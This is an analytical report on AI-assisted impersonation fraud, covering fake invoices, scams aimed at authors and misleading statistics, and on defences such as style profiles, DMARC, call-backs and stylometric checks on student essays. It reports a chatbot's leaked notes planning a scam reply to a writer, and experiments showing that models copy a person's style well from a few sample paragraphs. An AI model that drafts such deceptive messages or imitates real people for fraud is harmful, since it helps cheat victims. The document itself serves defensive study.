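The people who posed as Rubio and Wiles seem to have chosen their targets individually. Other criminals send thousands or even millions of emails in real people's names, which leaves them little time to learn how each person writes. Two recent schemes are fairly well documented. One used executives' names on false invoices, and the other uses the names of famous authors, editors and literary agents to get money from writers.

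### A million emails about an invoice

Between 3 and 5 August 2026 somebody sent more than a million emails to companies, mostly in the United States. Each seemed to come from a senior executive of the recipient's own company and told accounts staff to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000 by bank transfer. Microsoft (2026), which detected the campaign, described what the emails contained:

- a short note in which the executive approved the invoice;
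- a detailed invoice for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, with the criminals' bank details;
- two "forwarded" emails in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow. The criminals had registered a similar web address on 31 July and made up the correspondence.

The false correspondence gave an accounts clerk a reason for the payment. Mimecast, an email security company, had already reported invented conversations between executives and suppliers in August 2025. The false correspondence also gave the forgers more chances to make mistakes. In the forwarded emails, the executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the accounts staff, but it then came from the executive. The emails also lacked the header details that real forwarded emails have.

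Microsoft thought AI had probably helped make the template. Most of its evidence came from the email's HTML, the layout code that recipients do not normally see.

| Sign of AI | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Long comments in the code describing each part | Careful programmers write these too |
| Labelled sections, with headings in capitals and rows of equals signs | Programmers have long laid out code this way |
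| Em dashes | Many people use them, and word processors insert them |
| Very uniform construction | Ordinary mail-merge software produces this |

Together, these signs make it fairly likely that AI wrote some of the code, because a fraudster has little reason to explain the layout in long comments. They are much weaker evidence that AI wrote the text, since a person could have written it and asked a chatbot to format it. Some subject lines contained the phrase "ACH Parment" (ACH is an American system for bank transfers). A model would be unlikely to make that mistake by itself, though criminals sometimes misspell words to get past filters. Microsoft cautions that the signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports this caution but also presents the emails as an example of criminals' increasing use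 of AI, although one campaign cannot show an increase.

Microsoft does not report that the emails imitated any executive's style, and they probably didn't. The story and the invoice numbers stayed largely the same from one company to the next, while names and other details changed. Executives write differently from one another, so a shared template could match the style of only a few of them, and only by luck. The approval note was also so short that a clerk had little to compare with her boss's real emails.

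It is not publicly known whether any company paid. Microsoft's filters removed some of the emails only after delivery, so those reached an inbox. The click rates from the university experiments don't show how many companies would pay, because paying an invoice takes much more than a click. But the criminals could profit from even a very low success rate. If one email in 100,000 led to a payment, a million emails would bring in nearly $500,000.

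Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of this kind that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A model could in principle write each email in a different executive's style, but the criminals would first need writing samples from thousands of executives.

### Flattering emails to writers

Since 2025 many writers have received emails that praise their books in detail and seem to come from someone important in publishing. Victoria Strauss has documented these on Writer Beware, a blog sponsored by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. Writer Beware's *Watch Out for This Scam Impersonating Editors at Major Publishing Houses* (2026) explains how one common version leads to a fee:

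1. An "editor" at a large publisher admires the book and asks whether the writer has an agent.
2. After some friendly messages, the editor recommends one.
3. The "agent" asks for the manuscript, finds something wrong and suggests a professional who can fix it.
4. The professional charges several hundred dollars.

The same scammer or group plays all these people. Strauss tested one supposed agent by sending a proposal for a fantasy novel of 593,750 words, whose plot came from a television series about a chemistry teacher who makes drugs. She used her own name and included links to Writer Beware. The agent objected only to the format of her letter and referred her to a consultant, who asked for $700. Either nobody had read her message closely or nobody cared what it said. Another "agent" in the same scheme turned her down, so a person may have been checking some of the messages.

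The emails begin as templates with gaps for personal details, which a chatbot normally fills in from what is online about the recipient. Sometimes the senders forget to fill the gaps. Writer Beware's *If a Famous Author Calls, Hang Up* (2025) reproduces a message from someone posing as Stephen King, with a blank where the title of the recipient's book should be. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026) shows a similar email in the name of Rakia Clark, a real editor at HarperCollins. It has gaps for the book's themes and genre, and introduces her as "rakiaclarkharpercollins".

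Scammers also use chatbots for later messages. In May 2026 one scammer accidentally sent a writer a chatbot's notes along with the reply it had drafted. The notes described the writer as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged" and gave reasons why it was too early to include a payment link. Such notes are much stronger evidence of AI use than comments in an email's code, because they contain the chatbot's plan for the deception.

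As with the invoices, the same wording under different names is good evidence that some of these emails do not imitate each person's style. Strauss found the same phrases, including "there may be scope for a broader conversation", in emails from supposed editors at several publishers. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* (2026) reports identical emails in the names of three literary agents.

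Postrel's *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"* reproduces one of the emails and quotes the novelist Neal Stephenson, whose name appeared on some of them, calling them "AI slop that I wouldn't be caught dead writing". Stephenson has an obvious reason to disown the emails, but their wording supports him. A scammer posing as Stephenson told a children's author "What struck me first was the warmth of the premise", and one posing as J.K. Rowling told Postrel "What struck me most was the way" she combined different kinds of history. Strauss lists similar phrases among the signs of a chatbot.

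The scammers could easily have found samples of these novelists' writing, but they probably had little need for them. Most recipients had never had an email from the supposed sender, so they could not notice a mismatch in style. They could, however, look up the name to check that the person was real. By June 2026 the scammers had stopped inventing agents and were using only the names of real ones. There is no sign that they made a similar effort with style.

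Scam emails to authors use praise to personalise the message. Authors Guild's *Rise in Email Scams Targeting Authors* (2026) suggests that they summarise the writer's work to make the sender seem knowledgeable and to attract attention. The summaries also flatter people who may have waited months for a real publisher to reply.

By late June 2026, Strauss had received nearly 200 reports of scammers posing as editors, and several writers had lost money. In the version where scammers pose as famous authors, one writer paid a recommended marketer more than £2,000. The marketer did provide social media posts and mass emails, but they reached few real readers.

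These reports can't show how often the scam succeeds. Most people who contact Strauss have already recognised the scam or suspect it, while those who have paid may be too embarrassed to write or may not know they were cheated. Strauss thinks a single email might seem plausible, but some writers receive several a day, and the similarities are then obvious. Writers can recognise the scam from these similarities without knowing how the real Stephen King writes an email.

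### What the FBI's loss figures count

The false invoices are an attempt at business email compromise. The best-known figures for losses from this crime come from the FBI, most recently in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Business email compromise, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
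| Labelled as AI-related | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Share labelled as AI-related | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total. The FBI labelled one case in 200 as involving AI, but the true share could be different, because the FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint refers to AI. A clerk who paid a false invoice usually can't tell what wrote the email, and has no reason to mention AI unless she suspects it. Someone else might blame AI wrongly. The label also covers cloned voices, so even a correct label does not mean that AI wrote any text.

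The same problem affects the FBI's total of 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses across all types of crime. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" could be labelled AI-related even if the fraudsters never used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls $632 million of investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the label doesn't confirm that the fraudsters used AI.

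Writing for the email security company Abnormal AI, Kalfar (2026) says in *$893M in Losses* that the FBI's figures show AI accelerating business email compromise. They cannot show this, because the FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years. The FBI's three-year comparison for older victims has no AI numbers for 2023 or 2024.

The figures do not show how often scammers imitate a person's writing style. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write emails "mimicking a company's CEO", but has no label for complaints where this happened. An email that perfectly copied an executive's style and a clumsy one sent from the same executive's stolen account would each count as one complaint. Scams aimed at writers probably appear under other headings, such as advance-fee fraud, if the victims report them at all.

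### Copying a sender's style from stolen mail

The most worrying possibility is that a criminal steals someone's messages and has a model write new ones in the same style. Unless the criminal uses an open-weight model, companies that run chatbots are well placed to find such cases, because they may be able to see both the stolen messages and the request to imitate them.

Some of these companies publish accounts of how criminals have misused their models. Anthropic (2025) includes four case studies of fraud with its Claude models: a shop for stolen card details, a romance scam bot, services for creating false identities, and the analysis of data that malicious software had stolen. In the last case, the criminal used the data to profile victims, which is different from writing in their style.

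The closest match comes from research by Barracuda, another email security company. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who got into a chief executive's mailbox and used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to write to the finance team in the executive's style. The team changed the bank details for a payment, and the money went to the attacker. However, Cyber Daily says the same research describes a technique, so Barracuda may have staged the attack. Even if the victim was real, the email came from the executive's own account and referred to a payment already under way, which might have been enough to convince the team without any imitation.

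Abnormal AI also says that criminals can use AI tools to study someone's earlier messages and copy their style convincingly. The experiments with fine-tuned models make this plausible, but none of this evidence confirms a case in which criminals copied a sender's style from stolen mail.

### Percentages from security companies

Security companies often publish estimates of the share of phishing emails that AI wrote, and news reports repeat them. The companies can rarely ask the criminals, so they infer whether AI was used from the text or code, usually with an AI-text detector. For example, Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* describes a project that set out to train a model on the differences between human and AI writing, using over 70,000 emails. The article notes that some words, such as "delves", became much more common in scientific papers after chatbots appeared. That is good evidence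 of a change across millions of papers, but a single "delves" is weak evidence that AI wrote a particular email.

A detector's errors can distort the percentage badly:

reported share = (true share × detection rate) + (human share × false positive rate)

Suppose that AI wrote 10 per cent of the phishing emails in a company's sample, and that the company's detector recognises 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 15 per cent of the human-written ones. The company would report that AI wrote 22.5 per cent of the emails (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15), more than twice the true figure. If the detector missed most AI text, the estimate could be too low. Readers can correct for these errors only if the company publishes both error rates, measured on real phishing emails, because text that researchers generate for a test may differ from what criminals send.

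The result also depends on whether a company counts emails or campaigns. The August campaign sent more than a million emails from essentially one template. If AI wrote that template, a company that counts emails would record more than a million AI-written emails, while a company that counts campaigns would record one. Each company also sees only the emails sent to its own customers, and may leave out the phishing that its filters missed.

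"AI-written" is a vague category too. It might include an email that a criminal wrote and then asked a chatbot to translate or correct. Good writing and accurate personal details are weak evidence that AI was used. In *Spear-phishing*, Lipson, a journalist at the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a fake invitation to give a paid lecture, which accurately summarised her work. She thought fraudsters had "almost certainly" used AI. She may well be right, but the Braunschweig experiment showed that people can write such emails quickly too.

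These companies also sell protection against the threat they measure, which is a good reason to ask how they calculated their figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Even an accurate percentage would not show how often criminals imitate a particular person's style, because it would also include generic password-reset scams written by chatbots.

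## Defending email: style profiles, sender checks and call-backs

Some email defences learn how a person writes and flag messages in that person's name that do not match the style. Only these defences target style imitation itself. Others ignore style and check where a message came from, what it asks for, or whether the supposed sender confirms it by phone.

### How a style profile works

Stringhini and Thonnard (2014), in *That Ain't You*, describe IdentityMailer, a research system meant to catch emails that an attacker sends from an employee's real account. Its design has three stages:

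1. **Features.** The program turns each email into a list of numbers. More than 500 of them describe writing habits, such as how often the employee uses "although" or puts a comma in large numbers. Others record the time, the recipients, any links and whether there is a signature.
2. **Training.** The program compares the employee's past emails with an equal number by other people and learns which habits set the employee apart. A habit that everyone shares counts for little.
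3. **Decision.** If a new email does not fit the profile, the program holds it and asks the employee to confirm it, for example with a code sent to their phone. If the employee does so, the email goes out and becomes part of the profile. Otherwise the program discards it.

Stringhini and Thonnard tested the profiles on the emails of 148 Enron employees. For people who had sent 1,000 emails, IdentityMailer caught about 90 per cent of emails written by others but also flagged one in 12 genuine ones. With 8,000 emails to learn from, it caught 96 per cent and flagged one in 58. They consider this acceptable, but each person in the first group would have to confirm their identity nearly three times a day if they sent 33 emails daily, the number the researchers give as typical.

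The program did much worse when it used style alone, without the times, recipients and other habits. It flagged 22 per cent of genuine emails by people with 1,000 sent emails, and almost 10 per cent for those with 8,000. The main reason is probably that emails are short. Half of the Enron emails had fewer than 100 words, and 78 per cent had fewer than the 250 or so that earlier research had found necessary. A fraudulent request for a bank transfer may have only fifteen words, while the forensic methods that withstood prompted imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests used about 500.

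### A commercial version

In 2018 the security company Trend Micro announced Writing Style DNA (Trend Micro, 2018), which models an executive's writing style using more than 7,000 characteristics. According to Trend Micro's *Using Writing Style Checks to Stop CEO Impersonations*, the software learns from 300 to 500 of the executive's sent emails. It examines only external emails sent under a name similar to the executive's, and only after they have passed other checks. If the style does not match, the software warns the recipient to verify the sender before acting.

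Trend Micro reported that in several months of internal use the software caught 15 extra attacks impersonating its chief executive, Eva Chen, without a false positive. Test customers found another 15 attacks at seven organisations. These are the company's own results, and it did not say how many genuine emails the software had examined. They also don't show how much the style analysis contributed, because a simple rule that flagged every outside email in Chen's name might have caught the same 15. Such a rule would also flag genuine emails sent from executives' personal accounts, and many test customers discovered that their executives used such accounts.

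Trend Micro said at launch that the product could also spot attackers who hijack real accounts. But the process it described starts with emails from outside the customer's company, so it would miss a hijacked account inside that company.

Trend Micro still offers Writing Style DNA as an additional layer in a larger product, though its standard email security licence does not include it. One current version covers ten languages.

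### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one email in 100,000 is an impersonation and that a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of genuine emails. Among 100,000 emails, it will flag about 100 genuine ones and at most one impersonation, so at least 99 per cent of its alarms will be false even if it never misses an attack. This is known as the base-rate effect, in which even a small error rate on genuine emails produces far more false alarms than correct ones because attacks are so rare.

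The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Sophos' *Using AI to fight hand-crafted business email compromise* describes a model that caught 90 per cent of such emails with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. An alarm from it is therefore 900 times as probable for an attack as for a genuine email (0.9 ÷ 0.001), which sounds like overwhelming evidence. But the prior odds are tiny:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 900 ≈ 0.009

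The odds are still about 111 to 1 that the flagged email is genuine.

The assumed rate of attacks is realistic. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, analysed data in which fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack of this kind. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, studied 370 million emails from an American national laboratory, with fewer than ten known cases of spear phishing. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have meant 370,000 false alarms. An experiment with 18 legitimate emails, like the one by Heiding and colleagues, is too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough to use when attacks are this rare.

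How much a false alarm matters depends on who has to deal with it. IdentityMailer sends the query to the sender, who can confirm in seconds whether they wrote the email. Recipients can't check that quickly, and they will probably stop reading the warnings if 99 in 100 are wrong.

One solution is to run the detector only on emails that are already suspicious, which raises the prior odds that each one is an attack. Cidon and colleagues, most of whom worked for Barracuda, did this with a system called BEC-Guard. Its first stage flags emails in an employee's name with an unusual sender or reply address. When this stage was used alone, only 11.7 per cent of the emails it flagged were attacks. The second stage checks the flagged emails for suspicious requests or links. With both stages, 98.2 per cent of flagged emails were attacks, and the system wrongly flagged about one email in 5.3 million.

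### Writing assistants and deliberate imitation

Style profiles rely on employees writing their own emails. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, trained a small neural network to recognise one Enron employee's writing. For one test, Dube had GPT-4 rewrite the employee's emails in the tone of the New York Times and counted the results as inauthentic. The network rejected 83 of 86. This is a success as a defence, but the network could also reject a genuine email that the employee had asked an assistant to polish. Light corrections would change the style less than a rewrite in a newspaper's tone, so more of those emails might pass.

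A company could retrain a sender's style profile on emails polished by a writing assistant. The profile would then partly describe the assistant's style, which an attacker could imitate by using the same assistant.

In harder tests, which mixed emails by colleagues, fraudsters and GPT-4, Dube's networks flagged all the inauthentic emails, but also three of 73 genuine emails by one employee and four of 73 by another. At 33 emails a day, those rates would produce more than one false alarm per person per day.

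Style profiles also need a history of the sender's writing, and Stringhini and Thonnard put the minimum for their system at about 1,000 emails, which leaves out new employees. They also expected false alarms when assistants write emails for executives. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) finds the same weakness in profiles of programmers, and suggests identifying accounts without a stable history in advance so that the content of their contributions can be checked more closely.

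The evidence on deliberate imitation is old. Stringhini and Thonnard altered the measured features of 546 real spear-phishing emails so that each contained the impersonated employee's 20 most common words at that employee's usual rate. This made the emails easier to catch for 91 of the 148 employees. An attacker who has only the employee's mailbox cannot tell which habits are distinctive, and may copy ones the whole office shares. The most effective attack also used the employee's busiest hour and favourite contact, and got 8.4 per cent more emails past the detector on average.

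A language model fine-tuned on the stolen mailbox could copy far more than 20 words. Neither IdentityMailer nor Dube's networks were tested against such an imitation, which Dube lists as a question for future work, so it is unclear whether style profiles would catch the attackers they are most needed for. IdentityMailer also checks sending times and recipients, which would still help, though a patient attacker can learn those from the mailbox too.

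### What domain authentication proves

Domain authentication checks the part of an email address after the @ sign, called the domain. It combines three technical standards:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its email.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks with a key that the owner has published.
- DMARC checks that at least one of these passes for the domain the recipient sees. It also lets the owner say what should happen to emails that fail, such as rejection.

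*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of DMARC, which the internet's main standards body published in May 2026.

Passing a sender check shows that the domain authorised the message, but not who wrote it. The table uses Ho and colleagues' categories of impersonation, with a separate row for lookalike domains.

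| What the attacker uses | Example | Does DMARC stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's exact address, forged | alice@acme.com | Yes, if the company enforces it |
| The executive's name with an unrelated address | "Alice Good" at a free email service | No |
| A lookalike domain | acrne.com instead of acme.com | No |
| The executive's hijacked account | alice@acme.com, really sent from there | No |

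A lookalike domain can pass sender checks because the attacker owns it and can set up all three standards for it. The criminals behind the ServiceNow invoices of August 2026 had registered such a domain. A hijacked account passes because the company's own servers send the message.

Cidon and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the vast majority of organisations did not enforce even the authentication in the first row, because it is hard to set up and often blocks legitimate email. NIST's *Trustworthy Email*, a guide from the American standards agency, recommends all three standards and S/MIME, which lets individual senders sign their messages.

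### Checking relationships and requests

A detector can work well without using the text of emails. Ho and colleagues used only data on addresses, links, clicks and logins. Their system ranked events by how unusual they were, for instance a click on a link to a website that hardly anyone at the laboratory had visited. It raised fewer than ten alarms a day and found 17 attacks, including two that the security staff had not known about, but missed one known attack.

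BEC-Guard checks an email's text for what it requests, not for its style. Cidon and colleagues note that a departure from the supposed sender's usual grammar and style can be a sign of impersonation, but they decided not to rely heavily on it because many attackers take great care to look legitimate. However, the system learns which requests are suspicious from earlier attacks, so it missed an email asking for gift cards, which no attack in its training data had done. It also sometimes wrongly flagged emails from former employees who used personal addresses to ask for their tax forms.

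*PiMRef* (2025) proposes checking an email's claims of identity against known facts. A model can write a flawless email posing as a bank, but the check can still compare the sender's address with the bank's real one. This stops false names and lookalike domains, but not emails from a hijacked account, because the sender's address is genuine.

Proofpoint, another security company, argues that AI is making behavioural signs less useful because attackers can now make every message look normal. It wants detectors to assess the purpose of a message. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes Proofpoint's example of an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent got a differently worded question about a different property, from a different account. Every conversation ended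 with an invitation to a video meeting.

This is a vendor's claim, and the example supports only part of it. It shows that a detector that compares senders with their past behaviour is of little use against strangers, which was already true before language models. More than 60 per cent of the sender names in Ho and colleagues' data appeared in three emails or fewer. The article does not establish that AI wrote the enquiries, and it gives no evidence for the claim that AI can match a person's writing style. Some odd behaviour also remained, since one enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and turned into an "urgent" meeting 13 minutes later.

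Proofpoint (2026) still advertises software that detects "subtle behavioral changes" in users' communications. Abnormal AI, a competitor with the opposite commercial interest, recommends controls that look for anomalies in normal workflows (*How to Prevent Business Email Compromise*). The two approaches are compatible, and BEC-Guard combined them in 2019.

### Protecting accounts and payments

Many companies protect accounts with a password and a code sent to the employee's phone. A fake login page can pass both to the real website immediately and steal the session token, the data that keeps the user logged in. In August 2026 TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security brand, described how one click had given an attacker such tokens for a Microsoft 365 mailbox. The attacker used them to pose as a supplier and redirect payments.

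Phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or a hardware security key, which works only with the website where the user registered it, so an attacker can't use a fake page to steal a working login. This prevents many account hijackings, including those that would give a criminal years of emails to imitate. It does not help if malicious software steals a session token from the employee's computer, or if the attacker writes from a lookalike domain and so doesn't need to hijack an account.

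Calling back means phoning the supposed sender on a number the recipient already has, not one from the email. It can stop all four kinds of impersonation in the table, however well the attacker imitates the sender's style. Some foreign ministers did much the same by calling the State Department when they received texts in Marco Rubio's name. In its warning, Trend Micro advises recipients to use a phone number or email address from the company directory. An email to the real address would expose a lookalike domain, but if the account is hijacked, the attacker may answer. An incoming call from the "executive" also proves little, since the voice may be cloned.

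The rule works best when a type of request, such as any change of bank details, triggers it, because then nobody has to suspect the email first. A company that changes ten suppliers' details a month makes ten calls, and the base-rate effect does not arise. Those calls cost almost nothing compared with what a fraudulent transfer can cost. In April 2026 a commodity trading firm in Singapore sent $6.6 million to a fraudulent account in Oman, according to PowerDMARC's *NIST SP 800-81r3*, which cites the police.

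With two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another must release it. This protects against a single clerk who is hurried, frightened or dishonest. It fails if the second person relies on the same false email, so that person needs to check the invoice or the bank details independently. Both people should also give their approval in the payment system. The August invoices came with a note of approval from an "executive", which would have no effect in a company that does not accept approvals by email.

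### What training achieves

Training is meant to help employees recognise the emails that get through. Bruss's *Enterprise Scale Machine Learning For Detecting Email Based Attacks* cites studies in which the average employee still missed more than 30 per cent of phishing attempts immediately after training. The experiment at TU Braunschweig gave every group an advance warning, so it cannot show how many clicks the warning prevented.

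Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training in a randomised trial, sending ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) reports that employees who got training after falling for a test email did only about two percentage points better than those who got none. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training material, which may explain part of the result.

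These results concern training people to spot fakes, which gets harder as the fakes improve. Training can also teach a procedure, such as calling before changing any bank details. A clerk who follows it doesn't have to judge whether an email sounds like her boss, but she does have to feel free to call. Trend Micro points out that an employee may be so eager to please the chief executive that they respond without stopping to think, so executives need to make it clear that they expect to be called.

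## Essays written to sound like the student

The checks that protect email do little to catch cheating in coursework. An essay the student didn't write still comes from their real account, and the student can lie if asked whether they wrote it. Teachers therefore have to rely more on the text itself.

### Why students have a reason to imitate themselves

*AI Can Mimic Students' Writing Styles* (Klein, 2023) describes how teachers used to catch AI-written essays by knowing their students. Jeremy Sell, a high school English teacher in California, found one essay suspiciously bland and smooth, and felt sure when he saw that the student had spelled "poignant" correctly. Carly Ghantous, who teaches at a private online school, said she had relied on a sense that "this doesn't sound like you". SJSU Library's *I Don't Allow ChatGPT in Assignments* also suggests looking for technical language that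 the student has not used before, and Cal State Fullerton's *Addressing Misuse of Generative AI* calls a teacher's familiarity with the student very important in evaluating a case.

A change of style can also appear within one essay. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, a teaching assistant describes an essay in which one "posh" part seemed to be written by a postgraduate and another by the first-year student who submitted it.

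Software can also make the comparison. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) presents a neural network that compares a Danish student's new assignment with their earlier ones to detect contract cheating, which means submitting work that the student paid or asked someone else to write. Such cheating can be detected because the hired writer has their own style. A student could send the writer some old essays to copy, but careful imitation takes time, and a writer with many customers has little reason to do this. A language model can process the same essays in seconds, at almost no extra cost.

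The student also has an advantage over most impersonators, because they know which of their essays the teacher has read and can correct whatever sounds wrong. But imitating their own style is worth the trouble only if somebody will compare the new essay with the old ones. Many universities mark anonymously, so the marker cannot make this comparison. If a model also wrote the earlier essays, a match with them doesn't show that the student wrote the new one.

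### An experiment with academic essays

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report much higher success rates than the tests on reviews and messages. They used IvyPanda, a collection of about 128,000 academic essays, and kept the roughly 95,000 that passed checks for length and quality. They then built a verification program that works in three steps:

1. It turns two texts into lists of numbers. Some of the numbers reflect short runs of three to five characters, and the rest come from a small neural network that represents what a text is about as well as how it is written.
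2. It measures the cosine distance between the two lists.
3. It compares that distance with those of 100,000 pairs of human texts, half by the same author and half by different authors.

For a new pair at distance d, the program calculates two shares:

S = share of same-author pairs that are further apart than d

D = share of different-author pairs that are closer together than d

If S is greater than D, the method attributes both texts to one author. It correctly classified 97.5 per cent of pairs of human-written texts from the same collection.

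Jemama and Kumar then had five open-weight models imitate 1,000 authors in each of four conditions. In the first, the model saw only statistics about the author's writing, such as punctuation rates and common word pairs. In the second, it saw the longest paragraph of the author's essay and had to write about a different topic. In the third, it saw the two longest paragraphs. In the fourth, it got the first half of the essay and had to continue it. The table shows, to the nearest per cent, how often the program accepted the result as the author's.

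| Model | Statistics only | One paragraph | Two paragraphs | First half of essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6% | 74% | 91% | 100% |

Giving a model a paragraph or two of the author's real text improved its imitation far more than describing the author's habits, which barely helped. Model size mattered much less, and the smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one in every condition.

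### Matching a person and still looking like a machine

Jemama and Kumar also measured how predictable the essays were, using a quantity called perplexity. A language model reads the text and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If the text has N words and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the AI texts about 15 or 16, measured with GPT-2, an old and small model.

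An essay can match a person's style and still be statistically predictable. A verifier checks for one student's habits, such as long sentences and frequent semicolons. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are to a language model, and a model can write long sentences full of semicolons while still choosing the expected word nearly every time.

Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for an accusation. About 90 per cent of the AI texts scored 20 or lower, but so did 10 to 15 per cent of the human essays. The two properties are also not fully independent. Sample paragraphs made the two Llama models' output less predictable, raising their average perplexity from about 9 and 10 with statistics alone to between 15 and 20. Epoch AI likewise found in 2026 that three AI-text detectors caught almost all text from a plain request but missed 10 to 18 per cent of text that imitated a particular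 author.

### Why the essays were easier to match than reviews or messages

With two paragraphs to copy from, these models passed as the author at least 91 per cent of the time. In the Amazon test by Gupta and Ishihara, five of six newer models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Zeng and Nini conclude from such conflicting results that success depends heavily on the genre and the prompt. Academic essays are probably easier to imitate because they are formal and follow shared conventions, which suits a model that tends to sound polished, and because they contain few of the abbreviations and jokes that make text messages personal.

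But formality is probably not the main reason. The models were also writing essays when they had statistics alone, yet the program accepted only 3 to 7 per cent of those texts, not much more than the 2.5 per cent of pairs by different people that it wrongly accepted.

Subject matter is a more likely explanation. Each same-author pair was the first and last 500 words of one essay, whereas the different-author pairs came from different essays. An essay about nursing mentions nurses at both ends, so the program could do well by detecting a shared subject while relying little on style. This makes the figures for continuing an essay especially hard to interpret, because a good continuation stays on the subject whoever writes it.

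The one-paragraph condition is better evidence of imitation, since the models had to change the topic. But a model could have moved from nursing to hospital management and kept much of the vocabulary. Jemama and Kumar don't report checking for this or for copied phrases, which explained much of Gemini's success with the Amazon reviews. A useful control would be to have other people write about the same subjects and measure how often the program attributed their writing to the original author.

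This kind of success was harder in the tests on reviews and messages, because the models had to write about a new kind of product or rewrite a stranger's text. The essay experiment therefore shows that a simple verifier is easy to fool, but not that a teacher who knows the student would be. The result still matters for schools, because a student's essays for one course often share a subject, and software that treats a shared subject as a shared style would accept a ghostwriter's essay as readily as a model's.

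A test by Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, is closer to the real situation. They built style profiles from University of Melbourne students' earlier work, had GPT-4 answer the same questions as the students, and also told it to mimic them. They report that their method could identify differences in style, but the two Melbourne test sets were small, with 20 and 18 authorship problems, and the general essays averaged only 106 words. They propose the method as a way to measure how much AI has contributed, rather than as grounds for punishment.

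That restraint is justified because honest students also change how they write. *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School* (2019) cites earlier work on Danish students in which recent essays identified an author better than old ones. A change of genre can matter even more. When Jemama and Kumar tried their program on more conversational essays from another website, it wrongly rejected 1,349 of 5,000 same-author pairs, or 27 per cent. (By their counts, it classified about 85 per cent of all pairs in this test correctly, not the 94.5 per cent they report.) Even at the 2.5 per cent error rate for ordinary academic essays, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly question about 250 of them.

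### AI answers from students who did not exist

The best-known test of whether markers notice AI work took place at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) report entering 63 GPT-4 answers in online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Real students submitted 1,134 answers for the same five modules. Some exams required four short answers and others a 1,500-word essay, and students took them all at home without supervision. The researchers barely edited GPT-4's text, and the markers did not know about the test.

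Markers flagged only four of the 63 AI submissions, so 94 per cent went undetected. Two of the four flags mentioned AI. None of the 17 essays was flagged. On average, the AI submissions scored about five percentage points higher than the real ones, or just over half a degree classification. In the final-year module they did worse than most students, but that module had only three AI submissions.

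The test measured whether markers noticed AI text, not whether GPT-4 could imitate a student. GPT-4 had no samples to copy, the invented students had no earlier work, and marking was anonymous. The results therefore cannot show whether a marker who knew a student would have noticed a change in style, or whether imitation would have hidden it. They do suggest that a student in such an exam had little need to make AI text match their own style, because GPT-4's ordinary style went unnoticed.

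The 94 per cent figure may also overstate how much the markers missed. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* suggests that academics may hesitate to flag suspicious work because they cannot easily verify that AI wrote it. Some markers at Reading may have had doubts that they did not report.

*Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, a later study, avoids this problem by asking assessors directly who wrote each answer. Experts graded answers to medical school essay questions, some written by students and some by Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot scored as well as the students or better on most questions. The experts identified the writer correctly 36 times out of 68, or 53 per cent. They were right about 27 of 48 student answers but only 9 of 20 by Copilot. Here too the answers were anonymous, so the experts could not draw on knowing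 the students. There appears to be no published experiment in which teachers compared real essays by their own students with close imitations.

### How many students use AI, and for what

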